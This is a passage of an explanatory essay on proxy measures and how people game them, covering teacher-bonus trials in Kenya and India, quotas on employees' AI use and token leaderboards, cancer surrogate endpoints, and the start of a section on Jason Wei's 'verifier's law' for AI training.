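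The Harvard testing specialist Daniel Koretz argues that better scores on the sampled questions matter only if they show greater mastery of the whole subject. Jacob disagrees, arguing that it is worth something if more children can add fractions, even if the rest of their mathematics is no better.

Comparisons across the United States usually rely on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that carries no rewards for teachers or schools. Jacob, in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found that scores on several states' own tests rose far more than scores on the national one. The national scores did rise a little. *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports a committee's estimate that school incentive programmes had an average effect of about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile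 to the 53rd. Dee and Jacob compared states that already had such programmes with those that had to start one under No Child Left Behind. They found that the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.22 standard deviations by 2007, but they found no gain in reading.

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a randomised trial in 100 schools in western Kenya. A charity chose 50 of the schools at random for a two-year prize programme. Teachers in the schools with the best or most improved results on the district exams won goods such as suits and tea sets, worth 21 to 43% of a month's salary. To stop schools from discouraging weak pupils from sitting the exam, the charity gave anyone who missed it 15 out of 100 in six subjects and zero in English, an average of 12.9.

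If a share p of pupils take the exam and score T on average, the school's mark is therefore

F = p · T + (1 − p) · 12.9

A school can raise F by improving T or by getting more pupils to sit the exam. In the second year, when about 59% of pupils took it and the average score was 38, participation was 7 percentage points higher in the prize schools. That added 0.07 × (38 − 12.9), or about 1.8 points. Pupils who took the exam scored 1.66 points higher, which added 0.59 × 1.66, or about 1.0. So nearly two thirds of the improvement came from more pupils taking the exam. The dropout rate did not change, so the prizes had not kept more children in school.

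The charity also set its own exam, which did not affect the prizes. In the second year, the prize schools scored 0.14 standard deviations higher than the other schools on the district exams, but almost the same on the charity's exam. Most of the charity's questions that year required a written answer, while the district exams were almost all multiple choice. Pupils in the prize schools did better on the few hard multiple-choice questions in the charity's English exam, perhaps because their teachers had told them never to leave an answer blank.

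Teachers in the prize schools held more exam preparation sessions, but they set no more homework and were still absent about a fifth of the time. The prizes' effects on the two exams did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so some wider learning may have gone undetected. Glewwe and colleagues found no sign that the prizes harmed any outcome they measured.

### Teacher bonuses in India

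A larger trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had a better outcome. It covered 500 rural government schools and about 55,000 pupils, according to *Teacher Performance Pay* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Researchers randomly assigned the schools to five groups. In one group, each teacher earned pay for their own pupils' progress, and in another, all of a school's teachers earned pay for the school's progress. Schools in the third group each received a grant instead, those in the fourth an additional teacher, and those in the fifth nothing.

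*Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*, an early paper on the trial, explains that the bonuses were based on pupils' average improvement on independently run tests and came to an average of 3% of annual pay. It reported gains of 0.19 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.12 in language. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, reported that the gains had grown to 0.27 and 0.17 after two years. The two kinds of bonus worked equally well in the first year, but individual bonuses did better in the second.

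Pupils in the bonus schools also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers earned nothing extra. Muralidharan and Sundararaman interpret this as a benefit that spread from the rewarded subjects, which is plausible because a child who reads better can learn more from a science book. In the multitask model, this is the case where effort on one task makes the other easier. The pupils also did better on unfamiliar questions meant to test understanding.

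PDEL's *Teacher Performance Pay*, a summary from a policy research centre at the University of California, San Diego, adds that the researchers found no gaming and no difference in how many pupils left. The bonuses were three times as cost-effective as the extra resources.

Glewwe and colleagues question the wider gains because some of the unfamiliar questions were multiple choice, and skills pupils learned in exam preparation might have helped with those too. As in Kenya, teachers held more preparation sessions and were absent as often as before. But they may have taught better in class, which attendance records would not show.

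### Teachers' effects on scores and adult earnings

A second, unrewarded test can show whether learning extends beyond the first, but it still only measures performance on a test. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff instead followed pupils into adulthood. They began with each teacher's value-added, the average gain in test scores among the teacher's pupils, adjusted for differences such as earlier scores. They then linked school records for more than one million children to tax records.

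*Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2014) found that pupils who had a teacher with high value-added were more likely to attend college, earned more and were less likely to have children as teenagers. It estimated that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise the lifetime income of a single class by about $250,000 in present value, or $10,000 a child in a class of 25.

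These results depend on separating the teacher's effect from the pupils' advantages. If ambitious parents get their children into certain teachers' classes, those teachers will appear to raise both scores and earnings. Chetty and colleagues checked for this using information about parents from tax records, which the value-added estimates had not used, and found no evidence of bias. They also found that when a teacher with high value-added joined a grade, the grade's average score rose by about as much as the teacher's past results predicted.

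The economist Jesse Rothstein, who made the main challenge to this second check, repeated it with data from North Carolina and got much the same result. But he also found that when better-rated teachers arrived in a grade, its pupils tended to have scored higher the year before, when those teachers could not yet have taught them. This suggested that stronger pupils were arriving at the same time. Once he adjusted for this pattern, he found moderate bias in value-added, and the effects on later life became less certain.

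Chetty and colleagues argued in a reply that the link with earlier scores can arise even when value-added is unbiased, because some of those scores are also used to estimate value-added. For example, a teacher who moves up a grade within a school may already have taught some of the pupils. When they removed this overlap, the predictions were again accurate. The dispute is mainly about how much of the measured effect is due to the teacher. The moderate bias Rothstein reported would reduce the benefit of a good teacher but not eliminate it.

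### Why the results differ

Bonuses did more for learning in India than in Kenya, and the size of the reward does not explain the difference. A Kenyan prize was worth 1.8 to 3.6% of a year's salary, about the same as the average Indian bonus. Paying teachers individually cannot be the whole reason either, because the Indian schools that paid their teachers as a group did just as well in the first year. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that teacher training or the way researchers measured learning may also have differed.

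The scoring rules are a likelier explanation. A Kenyan school could improve its mark by persuading more pupils to take an exam, which is much less work than teaching them. The Indian scheme paid for average improvement, so every pupil's progress counted, and some of the test questions were hard to rehearse. Chicago's probation rule counted only pupils who reached a set score, and the city used only three versions of its test between 1993 and 2000. School officials acknowledged that some teachers kept copies, although Jacob and Levitt found no more cheating when the city reused a version.

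A narrow, predictable test lets teachers concentrate on the tested skills, as in the example of the 20 skills, and large rewards give them a reason to do so. Koretz estimated that a teacher incentive programme in Kentucky raised scores on the rewarded test by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, but had much smaller effects on another test. High stakes can also encourage useful work if the exam matters to the pupils. Glewwe and colleagues cite an Israeli programme with large individual prizes that raised weak pupils' pass rates on the school-leaving exam by 7 to 18 percentage points.

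The stakes also limit how far the research on adult earnings applies to decisions about pay. For most of the period that Chetty and colleagues studied, the school district did not judge teachers by their pupils' scores. Teachers had little to gain by altering answers or drilling a few predictable questions, so those with high value-added had probably achieved it by teaching well. If pay had depended on the scores, some teachers would have raised them in those other ways, and value-added would have been a less reliable guide to their pupils' futures.

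## Targets for how much employees use AI

Many employers that have bought AI tools count only how much their staff use them. This count measures an input, whereas a school test measures at least part of what the school is meant to produce. A manager can get the count from a server log the same day, but can seldom tell what any one use of the tool added to the firm's results.

### A quota of 200 queries a month

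Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a large Chinese medical-device company that they call MedTech Corp. In March 2025 the company gave its roughly 5,000 employees outside production an AI assistant, built on DeepSeek models and trained further on the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, instead of searching by hand for 40 to 60. By the end of the month, only 14.8% of employees had tried it.

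On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all of these employees to send at least 200 queries a month. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), an earlier case study of the firm, describes the penalties. An employee who sent fewer than 180 queries got a warning the first time, and repeated failures brought a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. For someone working 170 hours a month, that is about three and a half hours' pay, or one minute's pay for each required query. An employee with no use for the assistant might lose less by paying the fine than by writing 200 real questions, but pasting in an old question took only seconds.

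The share of employees who had ever sent the assistant a query rose to 46% by the end of April and 59% by the end of June, so about four in ten had still never tried it after three months of the mandate.

Those who did use it mostly stopped at the target. In a given month, 12% of users sent exactly 200 queries and only 5% sent more than 220. People who used the assistant whenever it helped them would have had no reason to stop at the same round number. Users also left many of their queries until the end of the month. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, and each of the last few days for 7 to 8%.

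Gong and colleagues had the full text of every query, whereas Jacob and Levitt had to infer cheating from patterns in pupils' answers. They counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched one that the same employee had already sent that month. To find off-task queries, they had a language model label each query as clearly work-related, loosely work-related or personal, based on its text and the employee's position, branch and department. The model's instructions included examples of personal queries, such as a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish. They did not give the model the date, the target in force or the employee's sales. Three people labelled 1,000 random queries in the same way, and the model agreed closely with the majority, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.815 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

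By these rules, 31% of queries under the 200 target were repeated or off-task. The true share of padding could be lower, because some employees may have repeated a question in the hope of a better answer, and asking for a wedding speech is a reasonable way to learn what an assistant can do. It could also be higher, because changing one word of an old query was enough to avoid the label "repeated", and the model labelled a query clearly work-related if it contained even one term from the employee's field.

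### Lowering the target to 100

Branches told headquarters that employees found the 200 queries time-consuming and hard to reach. In July headquarters cut the target to 100, without having looked at what people were asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched at once, eight more switched over the next five months, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. This confusion gave the researchers a comparison group:

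effect = (change in branches that cut the target) − (change over the same months in branches still at 200)

If monthly queries fell by 40 per employee in the first group and by 10 in the second, the estimated effect would be a fall of 30. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced all branches equally, such as a holiday or growing familiarity with AI. The estimate is accurate only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

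| Outcome, per employee per month | Estimated effect of the lower target | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Other, work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 |
| Sales (salespeople only) | +7% | +1% to +14% |

The fall in total queries, about 30% of the average, is the best supported of these results. Before the switch, queries followed similar trends in both groups of branches, and nothing the researchers measured about a branch predicted when it would switch. Query counts also stayed bunched around 200 in each branch until it adopted the new target. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall.

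The effect on genuine use is less certain. The estimate is close to zero, but the confidence interval includes a loss of 14 work-related queries a month, over a fifth of what employees in the switching branches had sent before. When Gong and colleagues allowed each branch to have its own trend over time, the estimated loss grew to 8.7 queries and was weakly significant.

The average also conceals opposite changes in work-related queries. Employees who had sent 180 to 220 queries in at least one month under the old target cut 39 repeated or off-task queries and 20 work-related ones. Everyone else cut 13 repeated or off-task queries and added 14 work-related ones. Perhaps a target of 100 was within reach for people who had given up on 200, much as a pass mark encourages teachers to help the pupils just below it. First-time use of the assistant also rose briefly when a branch lowered its target.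 The researchers could not see whether employees used the answers, so it is unclear how many of the 20 lost work-related queries had been useful.

There is better evidence that the most specific kind of use increased. The language model also scored each query from 1 to 10 on how closely it fitted the employee's job. A 10 required a concrete product and a particular customer, set of data, situation or constraint. After the target fell, employees sent 11.5 more queries scoring 10 per month.

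The sales result comes from more than 500 salespeople in eight branches. It remained when the researchers left out any one branch, and sales had not been growing faster in the switching branches beforehand. But 7% is surprisingly large. Salespeople sent about 30 fewer queries a month, which would save them an hour at two minutes each, or 0.6% of their working time. A separate comparison between each salesperson's better and worse months also suggests a small effect. Each extra repeated or off-task query was associated with 0.025% lower sales, so 28 fewer would correspond to a gain of only 0.7%. The quota may have done more harm than these estimates suggest if it took salespeople away from customers at the busiest time of the month, but the researchers could not separate the possible causes. The study gives fairly good evidence that the lower target did not hurt sales, and weaker evidence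 that it raised them by as much as 7%.

### Token leaderboards at technology companies

American technology companies tended to measure employees' AI use in tokens, the pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes, each about three quarters of a word. In early 2026 "tokenmaxxing" became a popular name for using as many tokens as possible, and some executives encouraged it. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of them. A critic quoted in The Star's *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* (2026) said that chief executives who did not know how to measure their employees' skill with AI had simply asked who was using the most tokens.

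An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. It listed the 250 heaviest AI users among more than 85,000 staff and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that total use on the board passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. A person could not type or read nearly that many in a month, but AI agents can use them because they work through long chains of steps on their own.

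The top user averaged 281 billion tokens, which would cost about $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, estimated that all of Meta's tokens would cost $900 million at list prices, or perhaps somewhat over $100 million with a discount.

The board went offline two days after The Information, a technology news site, reported on it. The Pragmatic Engineer wrote that Meta had abolished it, but Meta told Fortune that the employee took it down "at their discretion" and that the company had not asked for this. According to a notice on the board, it was taken down because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta also has an official token dashboard for software engineers. Munis reports that some employees ran agents for hours to raise their counts, but does not estimate how many.

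Amazon's Kirorank leaderboard ranked staff by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. The Financial Times reported that some employees gave agents pointless tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon had said that token use would not count in performance reviews, but according to Fortune (2026), several employees told the Financial Times they worried that managers were watching it anyway. Amazon closed the leaderboard in May and said it had never been a formal or approved tool.

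In October Amazon published new guidance for its software engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) emphasises outcomes over the choice of tools. The guidance calls token counts and similar metrics "deeply flawed", and warns that treating them as targets could raise costs and make software needlessly complex. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the guidance as telling engineers that if their work does not benefit from AI, "that is a finding, not a failing". The guidance says these engineers should document the reasons and tell their manager.

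But Amazon still uses the metrics. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, notes that the company wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week. In the guidance, Amazon defends usage metrics by saying that they have correlated well with the outputs that matter and that the teams using AI most are delivering more. As in Baker's model of distortion, such a correlation does not show that raising usage would raise output, because teams with more to build may use more AI for that reason alone.

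Under the guidance, managers should find out why the lightest users are not using AI effectively and check whether the heaviest users are delivering correspondingly more. An engineer gains little by wasting tokens if the manager then asks what they produced. However, according to the guidance, engineers may reasonably consider these metrics when they think about their careers, which gives them some reason to keep their token counts up.

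Wasted tokens are expensive for large companies. The Star explains that these companies pay for the tokens their staff use on top of subscription fees, whereas an individual subscriber is cut off at a usage limit. By June 2026, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). Chinese technology firms were setting limits too, and *China’s Big Tech Turns Cautious on Staff Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reports that Tencent had stopped sharing tokens out equally. A survey by the consultancy Bain, described in The Star's *Companies push employees to use AI* (2026), found that most large companies were struggling to justify their AI spending with efficiency gains. Axios reported that one company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in a month after failing to limit its employees' use, but it did not name the company, so the story is only an anecdote.

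### Getting people to start

The main argument for usage targets is that people need a push to get past the initial effort of learning a tool. Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, partly agrees. DORA, the research group on software teams that Conaway writes for, found that about 30% of developers trust AI output little or not at all. A leaderboard gives these developers a reason to experiment, and it can help a company find heavy users whose methods are worth teaching to others. But Conaway thinks the drawbacks are larger, and mentions reports of developers hiding their best prompts from colleagues to stay ahead.

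MedTech's experience supports the claim that a target gets people to start using AI. The share of employees who had tried the assistant tripled in the first month of the mandate. The mandate began in every branch at once, so there was no comparison group, but such a sudden rise is hard to explain otherwise.

There is less evidence that people will then keep using the tool because it is useful. If many employees had found the assistant valuable, more than 5% of users should have gone well past 200 queries. Under the lower target, 25% of users sent more than 110, which is more encouraging, although some of them may still have been aiming for the old target. No branch dropped the requirement, so the study could not measure how many people would have kept using the assistant without one.

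The quota also led willing users to pad their counts. When the target fell, employees who had tried the assistant before the mandate made 38 fewer repeated or off-task queries a month, compared with 23 fewer for everyone else. A firm that mainly wants people to try a tool could ask them to use it for a few real tasks, which would give them less reason to invent queries every month.

Software companies had similar trouble with older counts of activity, such as lines of code and commits (sets of changes that programmers save to a project). A programmer who replaces 300 lines with 50 clearer ones has improved the program but gets credit for writing only 50 lines. Token counts are even further from the goal, because tokens are an expense the employer pays to get the work done, while lines of code are at least part of the product.

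Some companies have tried to measure results instead. According to Conaway, the data platform company Starburst judges its use of AI partly by how quickly its developers deliver software and resolve incidents. Shopify, an online shopping platform, kept a usage count but replaced its leaderboard with a dashboard and added automatic checks to catch runaway agents. Its chief executive, Toby Lütke, still complained in September 2026 about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that colleagues have to spend time reviewing. Generating them adds to the sender's usage count, which doesn't measure the time colleagues lose.

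## Drug research and the results a trial can measure early

School tests and usage quotas changed how people did jobs they already had. In drug research, how long it takes to measure a result also affects which treatments companies pay to develop.

An endpoint is the result by which a clinical trial judges a treatment. In cancer research the standard endpoint is overall survival, the time from the start of treatment until death from any cause. It is easy to define and matters to every patient, but it can take many years to measure. The Cancer Letter's *Tagrisso increased OS in early-stage EGFR-mutated lung cancer* (2026) reports on a trial in patients whose tumours had been completely removed by surgery. Researchers were still updating the trial's survival figures after eight years.

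A surrogate endpoint is an earlier sign used as a proxy for a result patients care about. According to *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024), the two most common surrogates for cancer drugs are response rate and progression-free survival. Response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least 30%. Progression-free survival is the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies.

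The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts some surrogates as grounds for full approval because they are known to predict a benefit to patients. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* explains that a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit can support accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 for serious diseases. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check that the drug helps patients.

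### How a long trial uses up a patent

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) asked in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* whether companies neglect drugs that take a long time to test. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing. Drug companies nearly always file before trials begin, because a competitor might otherwise patent the drug first. Each year of testing therefore leaves a company one year less to sell the drug without competition from cheap copies.

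Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 show how much the wait for results can differ. One tested a drug for cancer that had spread to other parts of the body. A private company, Cougar Biotechnology, funded this trial, which followed the typical patient for 12.8 months and took three years in all. The other tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread. The government's National Cancer Institute funded that trial, which followed the typical patient for 9.1 years and took 18 years in all.

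Delay also makes a drug less valuable to the public, since patients have to wait for it. Budish and colleagues' model separates this loss from the company's. Let t be the number of years from patent to sale, T the length of the patent and p the chance that the drug succeeds. Let δ be the value of a year's use compared with a year's use one year sooner. It is below 1 because people prefer benefits sooner and because a better drug may come along. Then

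company's years of monopoly = p · (δᵗ − δᵀ) / (1 − δ)

public's years of use = p · δᵗ / (1 − δ)

The table applies these formulas to a drug that is certain to succeed, with δ at 0.95 and a 20-year patent. Later years count for less, so the figures are smaller than the number of calendar years.

| Years from patent to sale | Company's years of monopoly | Public's years of use | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
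| 3 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 58% |
| 10 | 4.8 | 12.0 | 40% |
| 18 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 10% |

Lengthening the wait from 3 years to 18 cuts the drug's value to the public by about half, but the company's reward by 92%. If managers are also more impatient than the public, the gap widens. A 1984 American law only partly solves the problem by giving some companies an extra half a year of patent for each year in trials, up to five extra years.

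### Trials for 201 groups of patients

Nobody can observe how long a trial would have taken if no company ran it, so Budish and colleagues used patients' survival rates as a proxy for trial length. A trial that measures survival takes longer when patients live longer. They divided cancer patients into 201 groups by type of cancer and, for most types, how far it had spread. For each group, they compared the five-year survival rate with the number of trials open to those patients between 1973 and 2011.

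| Stage | Patients alive after five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Not applicable | 523 |
| Localised (has not spread) | About 70% | 6,083 |
| Regional (has spread nearby) | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Metastatic (has spread to distant parts) | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Recurrent (has come back) | Not recorded, but generally few | 17,679 |

Across the 201 groups, a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. The difference was about 11% after adjusting for the number of patients.

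The trial counts come from a National Cancer Institute registry. Applied Clinical Trials' *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* objects that this registry is a non-random subset of the larger official database and gives a biased picture of cancer research. The objection is a good reason not to take the totals literally, but it would undermine the comparison between stages only if the registry missed more trials at some stages than at others.

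A more basic problem is that early cancers might attract fewer trials for reasons unrelated to the wait. They may be harder to treat with drugs, or patients may want new drugs for them less urgently. Blood cancers offered a way to check this, because doctors can see whether a leukaemia drug is working from blood counts and bone marrow samples. The FDA has long accepted such measures for leukaemias and lymphomas. In Budish and colleagues' data, 92% of approvals for blood cancers relied on a surrogate, compared with 53% for other cancers.

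If companies ran fewer trials because of the wait for results, the number of blood cancer trials should not fall as survival rises, and it didn't. At a given survival rate, blood cancers had about twice as many trials as other cancers. But where patients died quickly, so that a surrogate could save little time, the two groups had similar numbers. This is the most persuasive part of the test, because if blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have had more trials there too. An advantage limited to blood cancers that progress more slowly could still explain the result.

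Budish and colleagues also compared publicly and privately funded trials. Government funders, too, have reason to prefer quick results, and a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 9% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Excluding six records with apparent date errors, every trial longer than 20 years with a known sponsor was publicly funded. Of the six drugs or vaccines that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer, two relied on publicly funded trials and the other four on surrogates. The cervical cancer vaccines, for example, were approved because they prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease.

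These results don't show whether patents or impatience matter more. In a later presentation, *What inventions are we missing?*, Williams (2019) says that the estimates "cannot speak directly to patents". The results more directly support accepting valid surrogates and subsidising slow research.

### The estimate of 890,000 life-years

Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers, and the difference was largest where patients had already lived longest. To estimate what shorter trials might have achieved for other cancers, Budish and colleagues calculated how 2003 survival depended on 1973 survival among blood cancers, then applied the same relationship to the rest. By this estimate, five-year survival for those other cancers would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average.

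In their data, raising a patient's chance of surviving five years from zero to 100% corresponds to 8.1 more years of life, so a 13.2-point difference corresponds to 0.132 × 8.1, or 1.07 years per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003, that comes to about 890,000 lost life-years, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70,000 to 1.7 million. At $100,000 per life-year, the loss is $89 billion, with an interval from $7 billion to $172 billion.

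The estimate assumes that other cancers could have had surrogates as good as those for blood cancers, and that the additional research would have been as productive. It also attributes the whole difference in progress to the length of trials. Earlier diagnosis can make survival appear to improve even if nobody lives longer. But screening expanded mainly for breast and prostate cancer, so this effect should have made the blood cancers' lead look smaller. The estimate also includes the benefit of getting any drug sooner, so it overstates the loss caused only by companies' bias against slow projects.

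### Irregular heartbeats and deaths

A surrogate is useful only if it is valid, and a plausible one can be badly wrong. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the supposed mechanism, in which an extra beat comes before the chamber has filled, so the heart pumps too little blood and the rhythm can become fatal. A drug that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

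The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. Its researchers first gave patients one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, to see whether any suppressed the extra beats. By March 1989 a drug had suppressed them in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. For the main comparison, the researchers randomly assigned only these patients to keep taking the drug or to take a placebo, so everyone in it had already improved on the surrogate.

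According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died within an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 on matching placebos. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. According to NEJM Journal Watch's summary of the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). This is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

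A small trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, shows how easily researchers can overlook such a result. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that nine of the 48 patients on lorcainide died within six weeks, compared with one of 47 on placebo. Severe rhythm problems affected 8% of patients on the drug and 38% on placebo, but these figures covered only patients who still had heart recordings in the sixth week, so they left out those who had already died. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was effective against irregular rhythms and said they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

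The harm did not extend to everyone who takes these drugs. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes a comparison of patients with a different problem, irregular heart rhythms that start above the lower chambers. Over six years, those on flecainide survived about as well as similar patients at a research clinic. Doctors still prescribe the drug to carefully selected patients.

### Why correlation is not enough

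A treatment can affect survival through the surrogate and in other ways:

effect on deaths = (change in surrogate × deaths caused per unit of surrogate) + effect by other routes

Suppose 10% of patients with many extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 5% of patients with few. If the extra beats cause the whole difference, suppressing them saves five lives in every hundred. If damaged heart muscle causes both the extra beats and the deaths, suppressing the beats saves nobody, even though the correlation is the same. If the drug also kills five patients in every hundred, the death rate rises to 15% even though the heart recordings look excellent. This is Baker's problem of distortion, in which a measure tracks value well until someone acts to change the measure.

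Budish and colleagues give a similar example from prostate cancer. Levels of a protein called PSA rise with the extent of the disease, but PSA does not make the cancer spread, so a drug could lower PSA without prolonging anyone's life.

To validate a surrogate, researchers need trials that measured both the surrogate and the real outcome, such as survival. They calculate how much each treatment changed both measures compared with the control group. If treatments with larger effects on the surrogate consistently have larger effects on survival, the surrogate is useful for predicting the effect on survival in another trial.

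Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care sets thresholds for this correlation across trials, R. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* explains that the institute considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the whole 95% confidence interval for R is at or above 0.85. It rejects the surrogate if the whole interval is at or below 0.70, and treats anything in between as uncertain. At an R of 0.70, differences in the surrogate account for only about half of the variation in survival effects (0.70² = 0.49).

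Even a strong correlation is based only on drugs that researchers have already tested. A new type of drug may have side effects that the older ones lacked, which would change the last term in the equation. The same article therefore recommends validating a surrogate separately for each class of drug and each line of treatment (whether patients receive the drug first or after other treatments have failed). Researchers should also have a good biological explanation for why the surrogate predicts the outcome, although the heart trial shows that a convincing explanation can be wrong.

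### Cancer drugs approved on early signs

Many approvals rest on weaker evidence than this. Elbaz and colleagues examined 392 FDA approvals of cancer drugs between 2006 and January 2023, counting each approved use separately. About 78% relied on a surrogate. Researchers later tested 147 of these for overall survival, and only 38 (26%) showed a benefit. Another 130 remained untested. In total, 32% of all approvals had evidence that patients lived longer, including those that had it from the start.

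A drug without such evidence may still work, because a trial can be too small or short to detect a benefit. *Efficacy and Safety Evidence Supporting Cancer Drug Approvals in Switzerland* found that long-term survival data were generally missing at approval, so early figures may underestimate the eventual benefit. In the trials behind those approvals, the drugs cut the risk of the cancer growing or returning by 45%, but the risk of death by only 24%.

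Some drugs help patients live better without living longer. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* looked at 102 confirmatory trials of cancer drugs with accelerated approval. A third of the trials showed longer survival. Only 35 reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. Yet patients interviewed for *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* consistently named survival and quality of life as the outcomes that mattered most.

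*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates what accelerated approval cost Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, and what its patients gained. The study covered 90 uses of cancer drugs that won accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 Medicare patients received the drugs before the FDA had decided whether to make the approval permanent. They gained an estimated 76,000 years of life, 68% of them from three uses for melanoma and lung cancer. Medicare spent an additional $20.1 billion, including $11.9 billion on uses that trials had found not to prolong survival.

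The cost of each additional year of life ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. The breast cancer figure was high partly because the FDA took longer to resolve uses without a survival benefit. These took an average of 36 months to reach regular approval or withdrawal, compared with 16 months for uses with a benefit. Only 25 of the 51 uses that received regular approval had evidence of a survival benefit.

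Naci and colleagues' results for lymphoma also complicate the favourable evidence on blood cancers. Early access to lymphoma drugs cost Medicare $2.8 billion, with no estimated gain in years of life. But the researchers assumed that a drug with no survival data gave no benefit, and such data are often missing for blood cancers. In Elbaz and colleagues' sample, 59% of blood cancer approvals relied on trials with no comparison group. The surrogates that seem to have attracted useful research before 2003 may still be good, but trials with no comparison group can't confirm that for newer drugs.

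### Where a surrogate is worth the risk

A surrogate saves the most time when patients live long, as they do with early-stage cancer. Yet 85% of the approvals that Elbaz and colleagues studied were for advanced or recurrent disease. The limbic reports an estimate that, for cancer drugs approved between 2006 and 2017, using progression-free survival instead of overall survival shortened a study by an average of 11 months. If the drug works, 11 months can matter a great deal to a patient who may have only a year to live. But it adds much less to a company's time under patent than the 15-year difference in length between the two prostate cancer trials would.

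Companies have less reason to find out whether a surrogate is valid once regulators accept it. An invalid surrogate lets them profit from drugs that don't help patients, and the money they spend developing those drugs can't go to better ones. Confirmatory trials limit the damage if regulators enforce them promptly. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that, for approvals between 2013 and 2017, the time to withdraw a drug that showed no benefit fell from 9.9 years to 3.6.

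Research on early-stage diseases has the most to gain from a valid surrogate, but validating one requires the long studies that companies avoid. Public money can fill this gap, as it did for heart disease. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, identified high blood pressure and LDL cholesterol as major risk factors, and later trials helped confirm them as surrogates. Companies could then test drugs by whether they lowered blood pressure or cholesterol, without waiting for heart attacks and deaths. Almost all the main drugs that now prevent heart disease, including statins and beta-blockers, reached the market this way. Budish and colleagues point out that no single company had much reason to pay for the original research, because its competitors could have used the results too.

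## The rule that AI learns best what is easy to check

An AI developer who uses reinforcement learning needs a score for each of a very large number of attempts, so it is hard to train a system on tasks that take long to check, such as developing a drug when a single trial result may take years. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) generalised this into "verifier's law", which states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei predicted that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

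Checking a solution can take less work than finding it, about the same amount, or more. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and an essay can take longer to fact-check than to write. Preparation can make checking easier. An examiner who writes an answer key can mark any number of scripts against it, and programmers do much the same when they write tests for software.

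### Five properties

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train AI on. One of Wei's examples, finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons with sides of length 1, has all five. Another, a new diet for the general population, has few.

| Property | Packing 11 hexagons | A healthier diet |
|---|---|---|
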